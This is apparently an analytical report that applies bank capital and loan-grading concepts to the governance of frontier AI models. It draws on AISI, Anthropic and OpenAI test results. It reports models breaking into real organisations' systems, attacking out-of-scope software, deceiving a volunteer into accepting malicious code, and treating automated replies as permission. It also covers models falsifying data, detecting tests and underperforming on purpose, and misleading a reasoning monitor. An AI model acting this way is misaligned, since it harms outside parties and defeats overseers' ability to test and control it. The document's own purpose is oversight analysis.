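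The think tank IAPS proposed probability as a common unit. Its *Responsible Scaling* tentatively suggests that a company set one of its risk thresholds at one hundredth of the next, both measured before safeguards. If the higher threshold were a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the lower would be 1 in a million. Using probability would put biological and cyber risks on one scale, but someone would have to estimate the probabilities, with no more evidence than there is for setting a money reserve.

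A threshold can also move while the model stays the same. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 and its threshold for automated research in April and July. The automated research threshold, one of the few defined with numbers, is reached if, among other things, AI probably helped to double the pace of progress, so that a field that used to advance ninefold in a year advances eighty-one-fold. In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI merely makes up for a slowdown from other causes, because a steady pace is not a strong sign that progress is about to accelerate. Anthropic also admits that the threshold has been hard to put into practice. An examiner who finds a larger margin than last year should first check whether T has moved.

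### When the threshold is already crossed

Some of these margins no longer exist. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. It had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High, the level below. Critical is OpenAI's highest cyber level, so Astra has no margin left in that field.

Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, has reached the company's CB-1 threshold, the level at which a model can significantly help people with something like an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. It has not reached CB-2, the level at which a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise need to develop a new weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. The model's safety margin is therefore negative against CB-1 and positive against CB-2, though nobody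 has published a figure for the positive margin.

Once a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold, the limits of its capability are no longer enough to keep the public safe, and the developer relies on safeguards. The margin must then be the strength of those safeguards, minus the strength required at that threshold, minus an allowance for error in testing the safeguards.

Anthropic describes how strong safeguards must be in terms of the attackers they have to stop. At CB-1, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the model. At CB-2, even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to break the safeguards reliably. The same safeguards may therefore leave a comfortable margin against an amateur but none against a state laboratory.

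These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them alone. At CB-2, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as its CB-1 protections to more kinds of request, but the recommendation calls for a higher standard. Anthropic could therefore carry out its plan in full and still have a negative margin by its own recommendation.

Developers also disagree with outsiders about which safeguards a capability level requires. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model at the High level, safety experts accused the company of leaving out safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods, and said this model had not shown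 that ability. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, reportedly after operating independently for days. Fortune observes that this would seem to meet OpenAI's condition. An examiner can't calculate a safety margin while the developer and its critics disagree about how strong the safeguards must be.

The strength of the safeguards is no easier to establish. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed and is mandatory for its most capable training runs. That figure measures how much computing the monitoring uses, but it is little evidence of how much the monitoring catches. The same article reports OpenAI's admission that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, so it may be more useful to check whether monitoring is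 switched on at all. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported that OpenAI was by then rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

Testers can overestimate safeguards for much the same reasons that they underestimate capability. A red team finds too few weaknesses if it tries less hard than real attackers will, and attackers discover new methods after the test. In 2023 Anthropic expected red-teaming to take world-class experts at least many dozens of hours on each topic. It now aims for an internal team that finds more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its public bounty programmes combined. This standard is better because outsiders could check it by comparing the two lists of findings.

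A capability margin can survive the theft of a model, which no safeguard margin does. A stolen model that was well below the threshold stays below it unless further training adds enough capability to cross it. If somebody steals a model above the threshold, the filters and monitoring stay on the developer's servers, and the thief can train away the refusals for little money. Two developers with equally good safeguards can therefore be in very different positions, depending on whether their models would be dangerous without those safeguards.

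When Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider what other companies' models can do and how well they are protected. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, one more release may add little risk. This reasoning is sensible for a single decision, but it can distort a measure of soundness, because each developer may need less protection to pass when the whole industry becomes more dangerous. In 2023 Anthropic refused to let rivals' language models lower the standard for its own, to avoid a race to the bottom. Its current policy allows such arguments, but if one plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust that oversees the company must approve the risk report.

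### Whether a margin can count as capital

A serious objection to calling any of this capital is that bank capital absorbs a loss after it has happened, whereas a margin only makes a loss less likely. The invented bank's depositors lost nothing when its first loans went bad. If a model with a margin of 1.2 doublings causes an accident, the margin is still 1.2 doublings afterward and the victims have received nothing. In the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI says Astra was not involved, so the harm came from a model that the company had not placed at Critical. The model's distance below that level, however large, did not help Hugging Face once the attack had succeeded.

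On this view, a safety margin is closer to a bank's lending rules than to its capital. If a bank lends no more than 80 against a house worth 100, a loss is less likely because the price can fall by 20 before the house no longer covers the loan. That 20 doesn't count as the bank's capital, and the bank still needs capital for loans that lose money despite the rule.

The comparison with capital is strongest for errors about capability, which the margin absorbs as capital absorbs losses on bad loans. Suppose that, after Claude Mythos Preview's release, somebody finds a way of using it that doubles its time horizon. The margin below the imaginary threshold falls from 1.2 doublings to 0.2, but the model is still below the threshold. A second discovery of the same size would bring the margin to −0.8, putting the model above the threshold, much as a second loss of 5 made the invented bank insolvent.

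Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on such a buffer to absorb losses that the company had failed to foresee. If the company found that it had underestimated the capabilities of a model already in use, it would stop supplying the model to new customers and look for serious risks. Because of the buffer, it expected that it usually would not need to withdraw the model from existing customers.

A developer can't easily make a released model less capable, but its safety margin can recover if the threshold for dangerous capability rises. Anthropic noted that if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved, a model might later need less protection than it did at first. Governments and hospitals would do much of the work of improving these defences, so the developer has less control over its margin than a bank has over its capital, which it can rebuild by selling shares.

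The comparison between capital and a safety margin therefore works for mistakes in measurement but not for actual harm. A developer with a wide margin still needs money, its own or someone else's, to pay for the accidents that happen anyway.

Capital must also belong to someone who loses when it shrinks. In 2023 a shrinking margin could cost Anthropic's owners a great deal, because the company had committed to pausing training if its safeguards were not ready, and to managing its finances so that it could afford to pause. Anthropic now commits to delay only in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, or when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause. It argues that stopping alone could let the least careful developers set the pace, which may well be true. But if a company carries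 on after its margin runs out, the first loss falls on whoever the model harms, not on the company.

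## Weighing exposure by risk, as a capital ratio does

A safety margin does not show how far the damage from a model could spread. Two models can have the same margin even though one runs inside thousands of companies and the other runs only on a test machine. Similarly, the same amount of capital protects a bank's depositors better when its borrowers are safe than when they are risky, so regulators divide capital by risk-weighted assets. Pranav Mehta has proposed a counterpart for AI models.

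### Risk-weighted assets

A bank's risk-weighted assets are the sum of its assets, each multiplied by a factor for its riskiness. Suppose a bank lends 100 to a homebuyer and 100 to a company. Under the US rules in force in April 2026, a sound first mortgage on a home had a flat weight of 50 percent, according to Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution*. Assuming company loans have a weight of 100 percent, the bank's risk-weighted assets are 50 + 100 = 150. If it had lent all 200 to companies, they would be 200.

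The Basel Committee sets international standards for bank regulation. The table applies the minimums in the committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* to both versions of the bank.

| Requirement | Share of risk-weighted assets | House loan and company loan | Two company loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common equity | 4.5% | 6.75 | 9 |
| Tier 1 capital | 6% | 9 | 12 |
| Total capital | 8% | 12 | 16 |
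| Total capital plus buffer | 10.5% | 15.75 | 21 |

Common equity is mostly ordinary shares and retained profits. Tier 1 adds instruments such as preferred shares, and total capital adds long-term debt that ranks behind the bank's other debts. The buffer is a further 2.5 percent, all of it common equity. *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks* (Baudino, Beissinger and colleagues, 2026) explains that a bank may use its buffer in bad times but then faces limits on dividends. A bank that falls below the minimums counts as failed, and the authorities step in.

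Suppose the bank has capital of 16, all common equity. Its ratio is 10.7 percent with the mortgage on its books, just enough to cover the buffer. With two company loans, the ratio is 8 percent, which leaves nothing for the buffer.

### Mehta's three measures

Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* covers models that developers use inside their own companies. These are often the most capable versions, and most regulation does not apply to them until they are released. The paper proposes three measures.

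Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) is a rough estimate of how far the damage would spread if a model turned out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursued something other than what its developer intended:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective compute used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system the industry has produced. R is its reach, also from 0 to 1, which reflects how many users and other systems it could affect compared with the most widely deployed model. A and R each have a best estimate and a range, and the model's treatment depends on the cautious end of the range. A developer that reveals less gets a wider range and therefore stricter requirements.

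Cumulative Red-Team Hours adds up the time experts have spent red-teaming the model. Mehta multiplies each team's hours by a weight for its independence and another for its access. The access weight is 1.0 for a team that can examine the model's internals, 0.7 for one that can fine-tune it, and 0.2 for one that can only send it ordinary requests. He compares the measure to a haircut, the discount a lender takes off the value of collateral because its price may fall. A barely tested model may be safe, but its developer has less evidence that it is.

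The Alignment Robustness Score measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how consistently a model behaves safely under hostile prompts, on long tasks and in unfamiliar conditions. Testers check, for example, whether the model keeps refusing harmful requests and uses its tools with restraint.

A high ECAR, too few hours or a low robustness score leads to tighter controls. Mehta calls all his thresholds illustrative, and the paper reports no experiment. His worked example therefore shows how the arithmetic works, but it isn't evidence that the scores track danger.

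### Model X

The example is Model X, an imaginary research agent used by about 400 of a developer's own researchers. It took 3 × 10^26 operations of effective compute to train. It has broad access to tools and can work on long tasks but cannot deploy code by itself, so Mehta gives it an autonomy of 0.70, with a range of 0.55 to 0.85. Its reach is 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25. That is high for a model with so few users, because it writes code into a pipeline that feeds the company's products.

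Best estimate: 3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25

Cautious estimate: 3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10^25

The top tier starts at 5 × 10^25, so Model X is in it only on the cautious estimate. Mehta attributes this to the developer's partial disclosure of the model's tools, which widened the range for autonomy, but by his numbers the uncertainty about reach appears to matter more. If the developer fully disclosed the tools and autonomy settled at 0.70, the cautious estimate would be 5.25 × 10^25, still in the top tier. If reach settled at 0.15 instead, the estimate would drop to 3.8 × 10^25, even with autonomy at 0.85.

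Three groups have tested the model.

| Testers | Access | Hours | Independence weight | Access weight | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Full internals | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | Fine-tuning | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | Requests, with raised limits | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| **Total** | | **1,680** | | | **588** |

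The top tier requires at least 1,000 weighted hours. The developer's own team would have met that minimum alone if its hours had counted in full. Model X also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the minimum of 0.75, because its refusals hold up against fixed hostile prompts but weaken on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions.

Model X is then subject to four controls. It can send data only to approved destinations, it loses write access to the pipeline until an independent audit, and the developer may not give it more users or tools. Outsiders must also evaluate the model before anyone reconsiders its tier. This stops the developer from cutting the model's reach on paper and then claiming a lower tier without more testing.

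The weights give the developer a reason to grant outside evaluators more access. Model X is 412 weighted hours short. The developer's own team would need 1,373 more hours to close that gap, and the national institute would need 1,030 with its present access. With full access to the model's internals, the institute would need only 412. This is probably the most practical idea in the proposal, since it rewards a step that a developer can take immediately and an outside examiner can confirm.

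Hours measure effort, however, and are a poor measure of results. Mehta would discount hours that testers spend on weaknesses others have already explored, but a team that finds nothing could still receive the same total as a team whose findings the developer ignores.

The scheme also isn't really a ratio. When a bank's risk-weighted assets double, so does the capital it needs. Mehta says buffers should grow in proportion to risk, but his example uses tiers, and the requirements stay the same throughout the top tier. If the cautious estimate for Model X doubled to 12.8 × 10^25, the floor would still be 1,000 hours. Requiring 1,000 hours for every 5 × 10^25 would work like a capital ratio, and Model X would already need about 1,275 hours.

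### A sealed model scores zero

Because Mehta multiplies the three factors, a highly capable model that cannot affect anything outside its test machine has an ECAR near zero. To correct for this, he sets a small minimum for reach for any model above a certain capability. He would also recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changes.

The minimum on reach does not fully solve the problem, because a model with no tools has an autonomy of zero, and multiplying that by any reach gives zero. The formula would also need a minimum for autonomy, or for the whole product.

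A small minimum reach also makes little difference to the tier. If Model X, with its autonomy at 0.85, were sealed off and given a minimum reach of 0.05 (an invented figure), its ECAR would be about 1.3 × 10^25, roughly a quarter of the top tier's threshold. That score may be right while the model stays sealed off. But a thief who stole the model could connect it to anything, and a model can extend its own reach, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. If autonomy and reach both rose to 1, the ECAR of Model X would be 3 × 10^26, more than nine times the best estimate. A score based on present connections measures what a model can damage today, and an examiner would also want to know how quickly that could change.

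### What compute leaves out

Compute is the largest number in the formula and the one least closely tied to harm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the model. A developer that fine-tuned a model on laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses would therefore raise its ECAR by less than 1 percent, even though the model might have become far more dangerous.

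Training compute also leaves out the gains from extra computing while a model is in use, such as trying a problem many times or reasoning for longer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more computing to answer. If both models had the same autonomy and reach, the second model's ECAR would be one hundredth of the first's.

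Effective compute also depends on an estimate of how much training methods have improved. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations, using methods a year newer than the baseline, its effective compute is 3 × 10^26 on the low estimate and 6 × 10^27 on the high one. The high figure is 20 times the low one, whereas uncertainty about Model X's autonomy and reach changes its score by less than a factor of four. Yet Mehta takes the developer's disclosed compute figure as it stands and gives no range for it.

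Researchers are divided on whether to use compute at all. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes one camp that accepts compute thresholds if regulators design them well, another that rejects them as poor proxies for risk, and a third that would combine them with more direct measures of risk. Mehta is in the third camp because his formula includes autonomy and reach. He would also tighten the controls immediately after a dangerous result on a capability test, whatever the ECAR, which would address the virus example if someone ran the right test.

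### A scale that moves with the industry

Mehta scores autonomy and reach against the industry's current leader, and he considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the industry. But a relative scale can hide a rise that all developers share. If the autonomy of every developer's models doubled in a year, measured in a fixed unit, every autonomy score would stay the same.

Suppose the leader's autonomy doubles and Model X doesn't change. Model X's autonomy score halves to 0.35, and the top of the range falls to 0.425. The cautious ECAR is then 3.2 × 10^25, so Model X leaves the top tier because a competitor built something more autonomous. Growth in compute would still raise the ECAR, because compute is measured in absolute terms. Mehta also wants stricter requirements for everyone when the industry advances quickly, but one of his signals for this is the industry's combined ECAR, which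 has the same weakness.

US regulators already use both kinds of scale. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) describes two scores that determine how much extra capital the largest banks must hold. One divides a bank's size, connections and other features by the total for large banks worldwide, so it doesn't change if all of them grow at the same rate. The other mostly multiplies the same features by fixed numbers. A bank must meet whichever requirement is higher. Baudino and colleagues found that the second method almost doubled the average surcharge on the largest US banks at the end of 2025.

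Banks dislike the fixed scale. *The Federal Reserve Should Revise the US GSIB Surcharge Methodology*, by the securities industry lobby SIFMA, objects that scores rise merely because the world economy grows. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed adjusting the fixed numbers each year for economic growth and inflation.

The objection has some force for banks, since a bank that has grown only as fast as the economy may be no harder to rescue. It is much weaker for AI models, because a model's ability to help somebody attack a power grid does not shrink when a rival's model can do it too. An examiner could therefore follow the Federal Reserve and score each model against both the current leader and a fixed system from a stated date, then use the higher result. The fixed scale would have to allow scores above 1. Mehta does not propose this, but it would fit his formula easily.

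### How to shrink a risk weight

If their supervisors agree, banks can calculate some risk weights with their own models, which gives them a reason to choose assumptions that make their loans look safer. Suppose the regulator's standard weight for a company loan of 100 is 100 percent, and the bank's model gives 50 percent. The minimum total capital for the loan falls from 8 to 4, although the borrower is no safer. According to the Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017), many people had lost faith in banks' reported capital ratios by the height of the financial crisis.

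A low weight does not prove gaming. *Finalisation of the Basel III reform agenda*, by the German regulator BaFin, attributes some of the variation to differences in banks' business or to options in national rules. Baudino and colleagues report that the largest US banks' own models give an average credit risk weight of 24 percent, much lower than the standard weights give for the same portfolio. They conclude that the available data cannot fully separate real differences in risk from differences in method.

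The Basel rules include an output floor, which limits how much a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. The bank must use its own total for risk-weighted assets or 72.5 percent of the standard total, whichever is higher, so its models can reduce the standard total by at most 27.5 percent. In the Basel Committee's example, a bank's own methods give 76 and the standard ones give 140. Since 72.5 percent of 140 is 101.5, the bank has to use 101.5, and its minimum total capital rises from 6.1 to 8.1. Mehta describes the 72.5 percent as a cap on the bank's own figure, but it is a minimum.

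China applied the full output floor in 2024, and the euro area's large banks will reach it in 2030. In March 2026 US regulators proposed a blunter rule that would have no floor but would stop banks from using their own models for credit and operational risk altogether.

An AI developer would have the same temptation when scoring its own model's autonomy and reach, and *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* offers three remedies modelled on Basel's. Any trained evaluator could use standard tables to score a given set of tools and connections. Developers would publish both their own score and the standard one, so that outsiders could see the gap. Independent auditors could check the scores, with penalties for serious misreporting. The tables do not exist yet, and auditors would have less to check the scores against than at a bank because, as Mehta concedes, capability has no accounts that must balance.

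Copying the 72.5 percent floor would be a mistake. If the standard tables gave Model X its cautious score of 6.4 × 10^25, the floor would be 4.6 × 10^25, and a developer whose own score for the model was low enough could move it out of the top tier. A bank that gets the full discount still has to hold most of the capital, but in a system of tiers the same discount can remove a whole set of controls. The standard score should therefore probably count in full.

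Timing is another way to game a measure. The Federal Reserve wants banks to report yearly averages for some features it now measures on a single date, because banks can trim them just before the year ends. A developer could likewise disconnect a model from its tools on the day of an assessment. Using figures from a longer period, as Mehta does, would make that tactic less effective.

The robustness score is harder to protect because it relies on a standing set of tests, and a developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them. Mehta cites evidence that some models recognise when they are being evaluated and deliberately underperform. A model that can do that could also behave well only during the test. He argues that a developer cannot escape strict treatment by testing too little, since low hours and low robustness each tighten the controls. But this doesn't address a high score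 that overstates the model's robustness.

Money and Banking's *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements* lists two backstops, besides the floor, that bank regulators use alongside risk weights: stress tests and a leverage ratio, which compares capital with exposures regardless of how risky they are. Mehta has no equivalent of the leverage ratio, but a plain compute threshold could serve as one. Any model trained with more than a set amount of compute would need certain minimum safeguards, whatever its developer said about autonomy and reach. This would cover the sealed model with no tools, which scores zero on Mehta's formula. Ansari criticizes compute thresholds but considers them a useful first screen. A threshold would still miss models that get their capability from extra computing in use, so it could only supplement the weighted score.

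## Asset quality: the condition and security of a developer's models

Risk weights depend mainly on the type of loan. To find out which loans are going bad, examiners review a sample of the bank's loan files and grade the loans. They could inspect and grade AI models in a similar way, because two models with the same exposure may have very different defects.

### How examiners grade a loan

Most loans pass. For the rest, the OCC, FDIC, Federal Reserve and OTS's *Uniform Agreement on the Classification of Assets and Appraisal of Securities* defines three adverse grades: substandard, doubtful and loss. The OTS regulated savings institutions at the time. Examiners also use a milder grade, special mention, for loans that may deteriorate into one of these three. Suppose the invented bank has lent 2 to a bakery and can seize the ovens if the bakery doesn't pay.

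| Grade | What it means | The bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Special mention | A potential weakness could make repayment less likely if nobody corrects it | It loses its biggest customer but still pays on time |
| Substandard | Neither the borrower's finances nor the collateral protects the loan well enough, and the bank may lose money | It misses payments, and the ovens would sell for less than it owes |
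| Doubtful | The same weaknesses now make full repayment very unlikely | It closes, and the ovens might fetch 1 |
| Loss | The loan is worth so little that the bank should stop counting it as an asset | Nobody wants the ovens |

Examiners leave special mention loans out when they compare problem assets with capital, because the grade is only a warning. A bank has to write off a loan graded as a loss, or set aside a reserve for all of it, though the bank may still recover something years later.

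These grades combine how creditworthy the borrower is with how much the bank would lose if the borrower defaulted. The OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS (2005) proposed that banks and examiners judge the two separately. Examiners still use the old grades, but the distinction is useful for AI models.

Examiners also count exposures that the balance sheet does not show. The FFIEC's definition of asset quality includes letters of credit, which are promises to pay if a customer doesn't, and the unused part of customers' credit lines. If the bakery has borrowed 2 on a credit line of 5, the balance sheet shows only the loan of 2. The bakery will probably draw the other 3 when it is short of money and least able to repay.

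### What a developer owns

For this purpose, a developer's main assets are the weights of its models, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough computers can run the model.

An inspection would start with the models on sale, which resemble loans on a bank's balance sheet, but it would also need to cover models that are not products. Anthropic has reported four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Two of the four models were not on sale at the time, so a list of products would have left them out. One was a research model that Anthropic used only internally, and the other was an early checkpoint (a copy saved during training) of Claude Opus 4.6.

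Stored weights are like a bank loan that has been approved but not yet drawn. They do nothing while they sit on a server, but an employee or a thief could run them. An examiner would therefore need an inventory of every copy, including old checkpoints and models the developer decided not to release.

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and can't correct, monitor or recall the copies afterwards. The nearest equivalent at a bank is a letter of credit, which exposes the bank to a debt that isn't on its books. The comparison is loose because the bank owes the money under a contract, whereas a developer may owe nothing for harm that strangers do with its weights. More of the exposure therefore falls on the public.

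Open models are also catching up with closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering dangerous material out of the training data worked for open models of proteins, but that fine-tuning might undo the effect. An examiner should therefore grade an open model on what other people could turn it into, as well as on how it behaves as released.

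### Grades for a model

A loan's grade depends on the borrower and the collateral. At an AI developer, the equivalents are the model's behaviour and the safeguards around it. The following grades adapt the bank definitions and don't come from a published source.

| Grade | Condition of the model |
|---|---|
| Pass | Neither tests nor use have revealed a serious defect |
| Special mention | There are signs of a serious defect, but the tests cannot settle whether it would appear in real use |
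| Substandard | The model has a clear and serious defect, and safe use depends on safeguards |
| Doubtful | The model has such a defect, and the safeguards in place probably cannot contain it |
| Loss | The developer cannot find a safe way to use the model as planned and gives up the plan |

A defect here means a tendency to take unauthorised actions, so capability alone does not lower the grade. In December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The testers had asked the models to do this, so the result matters for the safety margin but does not reveal a defect.

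Capability does affect how much damage a defect can do. If Sol and Astra went out of bounds equally often, Astra's lapses would be more dangerous. This is a good reason to borrow the 2005 proposal and record both how often each model misbehaves and how bad the result could be.

### AISI's two tests

AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a cyber test from July. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total on two simulated networks. It left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

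| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| **Total** | **122** | **10** | **8%** | **19** |

AISI does not give the third column by model, but it follows from the fact that both of Sol's actions came from one run.

The runs were not independent, so the apparently large difference between the two models is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. A single agent carried out most of the actions in one sustained line of activity, and one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Bank examiners would call this a concentration. If nine borrowers default because they all supplied the same bankrupt factory, the bank learns less about its lending than it would from nine unrelated defaults.

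The test itself also contributed. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. AISI had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear such instructions were necessary. According to OpenAI, the prompt did identify the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. However, some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

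AISI then built a simulation in which other AI models stood in for the outside world, so no real system was at risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with its classifiers off, completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra often sent a request for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning described the reply as probably automated.

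Clearer instructions greatly reduced Astra's misbehavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes earlier figures from AISI, which show that Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. With so few cases, the true rate under the clearer instructions could be as high as about 1.4 percent (the top of a 95 percent confidence interval).

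OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. It measured how often a model given a difficult or impossible task went beyond its assigned scope, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports rates of 48.2 percent for Sol and 0.0 percent for Astra. The security company Socket complains in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings, although the system card contains them.

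Both rankings could be right. OpenAI built its test after the break-in at Hugging Face, and a developer may fix the failure it knows about without fixing a related one. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the card to say that finding no failures in these tests does not establish reliability elsewhere. The grade should be based on the worse result until someone explains it, because a clean result on one test does not cancel a defect found by another.

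### When a model suspects a test

Unlike a loan, which performs the same whether or not an examiner is reading the file, a model may behave differently if it picks up signs that its surroundings are artificial. This is called evaluation awareness, and it can distort test results. The model might behave unusually well to pass, or unusually badly because it concludes that nobody can get hurt.

The newest models often mention that they might be being tested. The testing organisation Apollo Research, whose results appear in OpenAI's system card, found that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at its maximum setting, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates were not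 substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because Astra was often aware of being tested and partly because Apollo had only three days for testing.

OpenAI tried to make a test that was harder to recognise. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to models, replayed each conversation up to the last step, and let Astra and Sol finish it. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In 9.6 percent of tasks, Astra's reasoning included a suspicion that it was being tested, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had voiced this suspicion, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer flags than Sol at the main severity level.

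The comparison suggests that voiced awareness does not account for the improvement, but it can't rule out unvoiced awareness. OpenAI also found that Astra is much better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning. When instructed to write its reasoning in a particular way, Astra succeeded in 60.9 percent of medium-length cases, against 16.1 percent for Sol. Much of the evidence about what a model believes comes from its written reasoning, and that evidence is becoming less dependable.

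AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its 29.2 percent figure. If Astra attacks outsiders only when it recognizes that they are simulated, the figure overstates the danger.

Two of Anthropic's incidents offer some evidence on this point. Both happened on the real internet while the models claimed that it was simulated. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later reran the model from points in the transcript, editing what it saw to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interprets the evidence in whatever way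 lets it continue.

AISI's July test produced a similar example. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent reasoned that the website it was using was probably real, but apparently concluded that the developers it encountered there were part of the test.

A model that misbehaves only in what it classifies as a simulation can still do real damage if it mistakes a real system for one. Say a model acts harmfully in 30 percent of the runs it classifies as simulated and in none it classifies as real, and it mistakes one real system in ten for a simulation. It will act harmfully in 0.1 × 0.30 = 3 percent of its runs on real systems. The one in ten is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the true rate. The 30 percent is close to the rate Anthropic measured for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident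 in a simulation. Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

Bank examiners give more weight to a borrower's payment record than to the borrower's explanation, and that seems the right approach here too. The equivalent record for a model is what it did while working. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further incidents as bad as the four. The search deserves some credit, but an earlier, smaller search had missed the fourth incident, and both relied on Anthropic's own models.

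A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor, much as a borrower's explanation can mislead a loan reviewer. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. An examiner should ask for a review that assesses the model's actions before looking at its reasoning.

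### Grading the cases

The models might be graded on this evidence as follows. Each grade applies to a model under particular conditions, since changing the safeguards can change the grade.

| Model and conditions | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | Harmful acts in about 30% of runs, always after calling the environment simulated | Special mention |
| GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards | Out-of-scope attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs without classifiers | Substandard |
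| Claude Mythos 5 with cyber classifiers | Broke into real systems without them | Substandard |
| Claude Mythos 5 as tested, without classifiers | The same incident, with little to contain it | Doubtful |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved its release | Loss |

The first row is the most debatable. A strict examiner could call those models substandard, because real models do mistake real systems for simulated ones. The third row relies on Anthropic's finding that the cyber classifiers on a related model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the Mythos 5 incident.

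GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest equivalent to a bank's write-off. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* connects the decision to the kind of behaviour AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gave up whatever the model would have earned, as a bank gives up the interest and principal on a bad loan.

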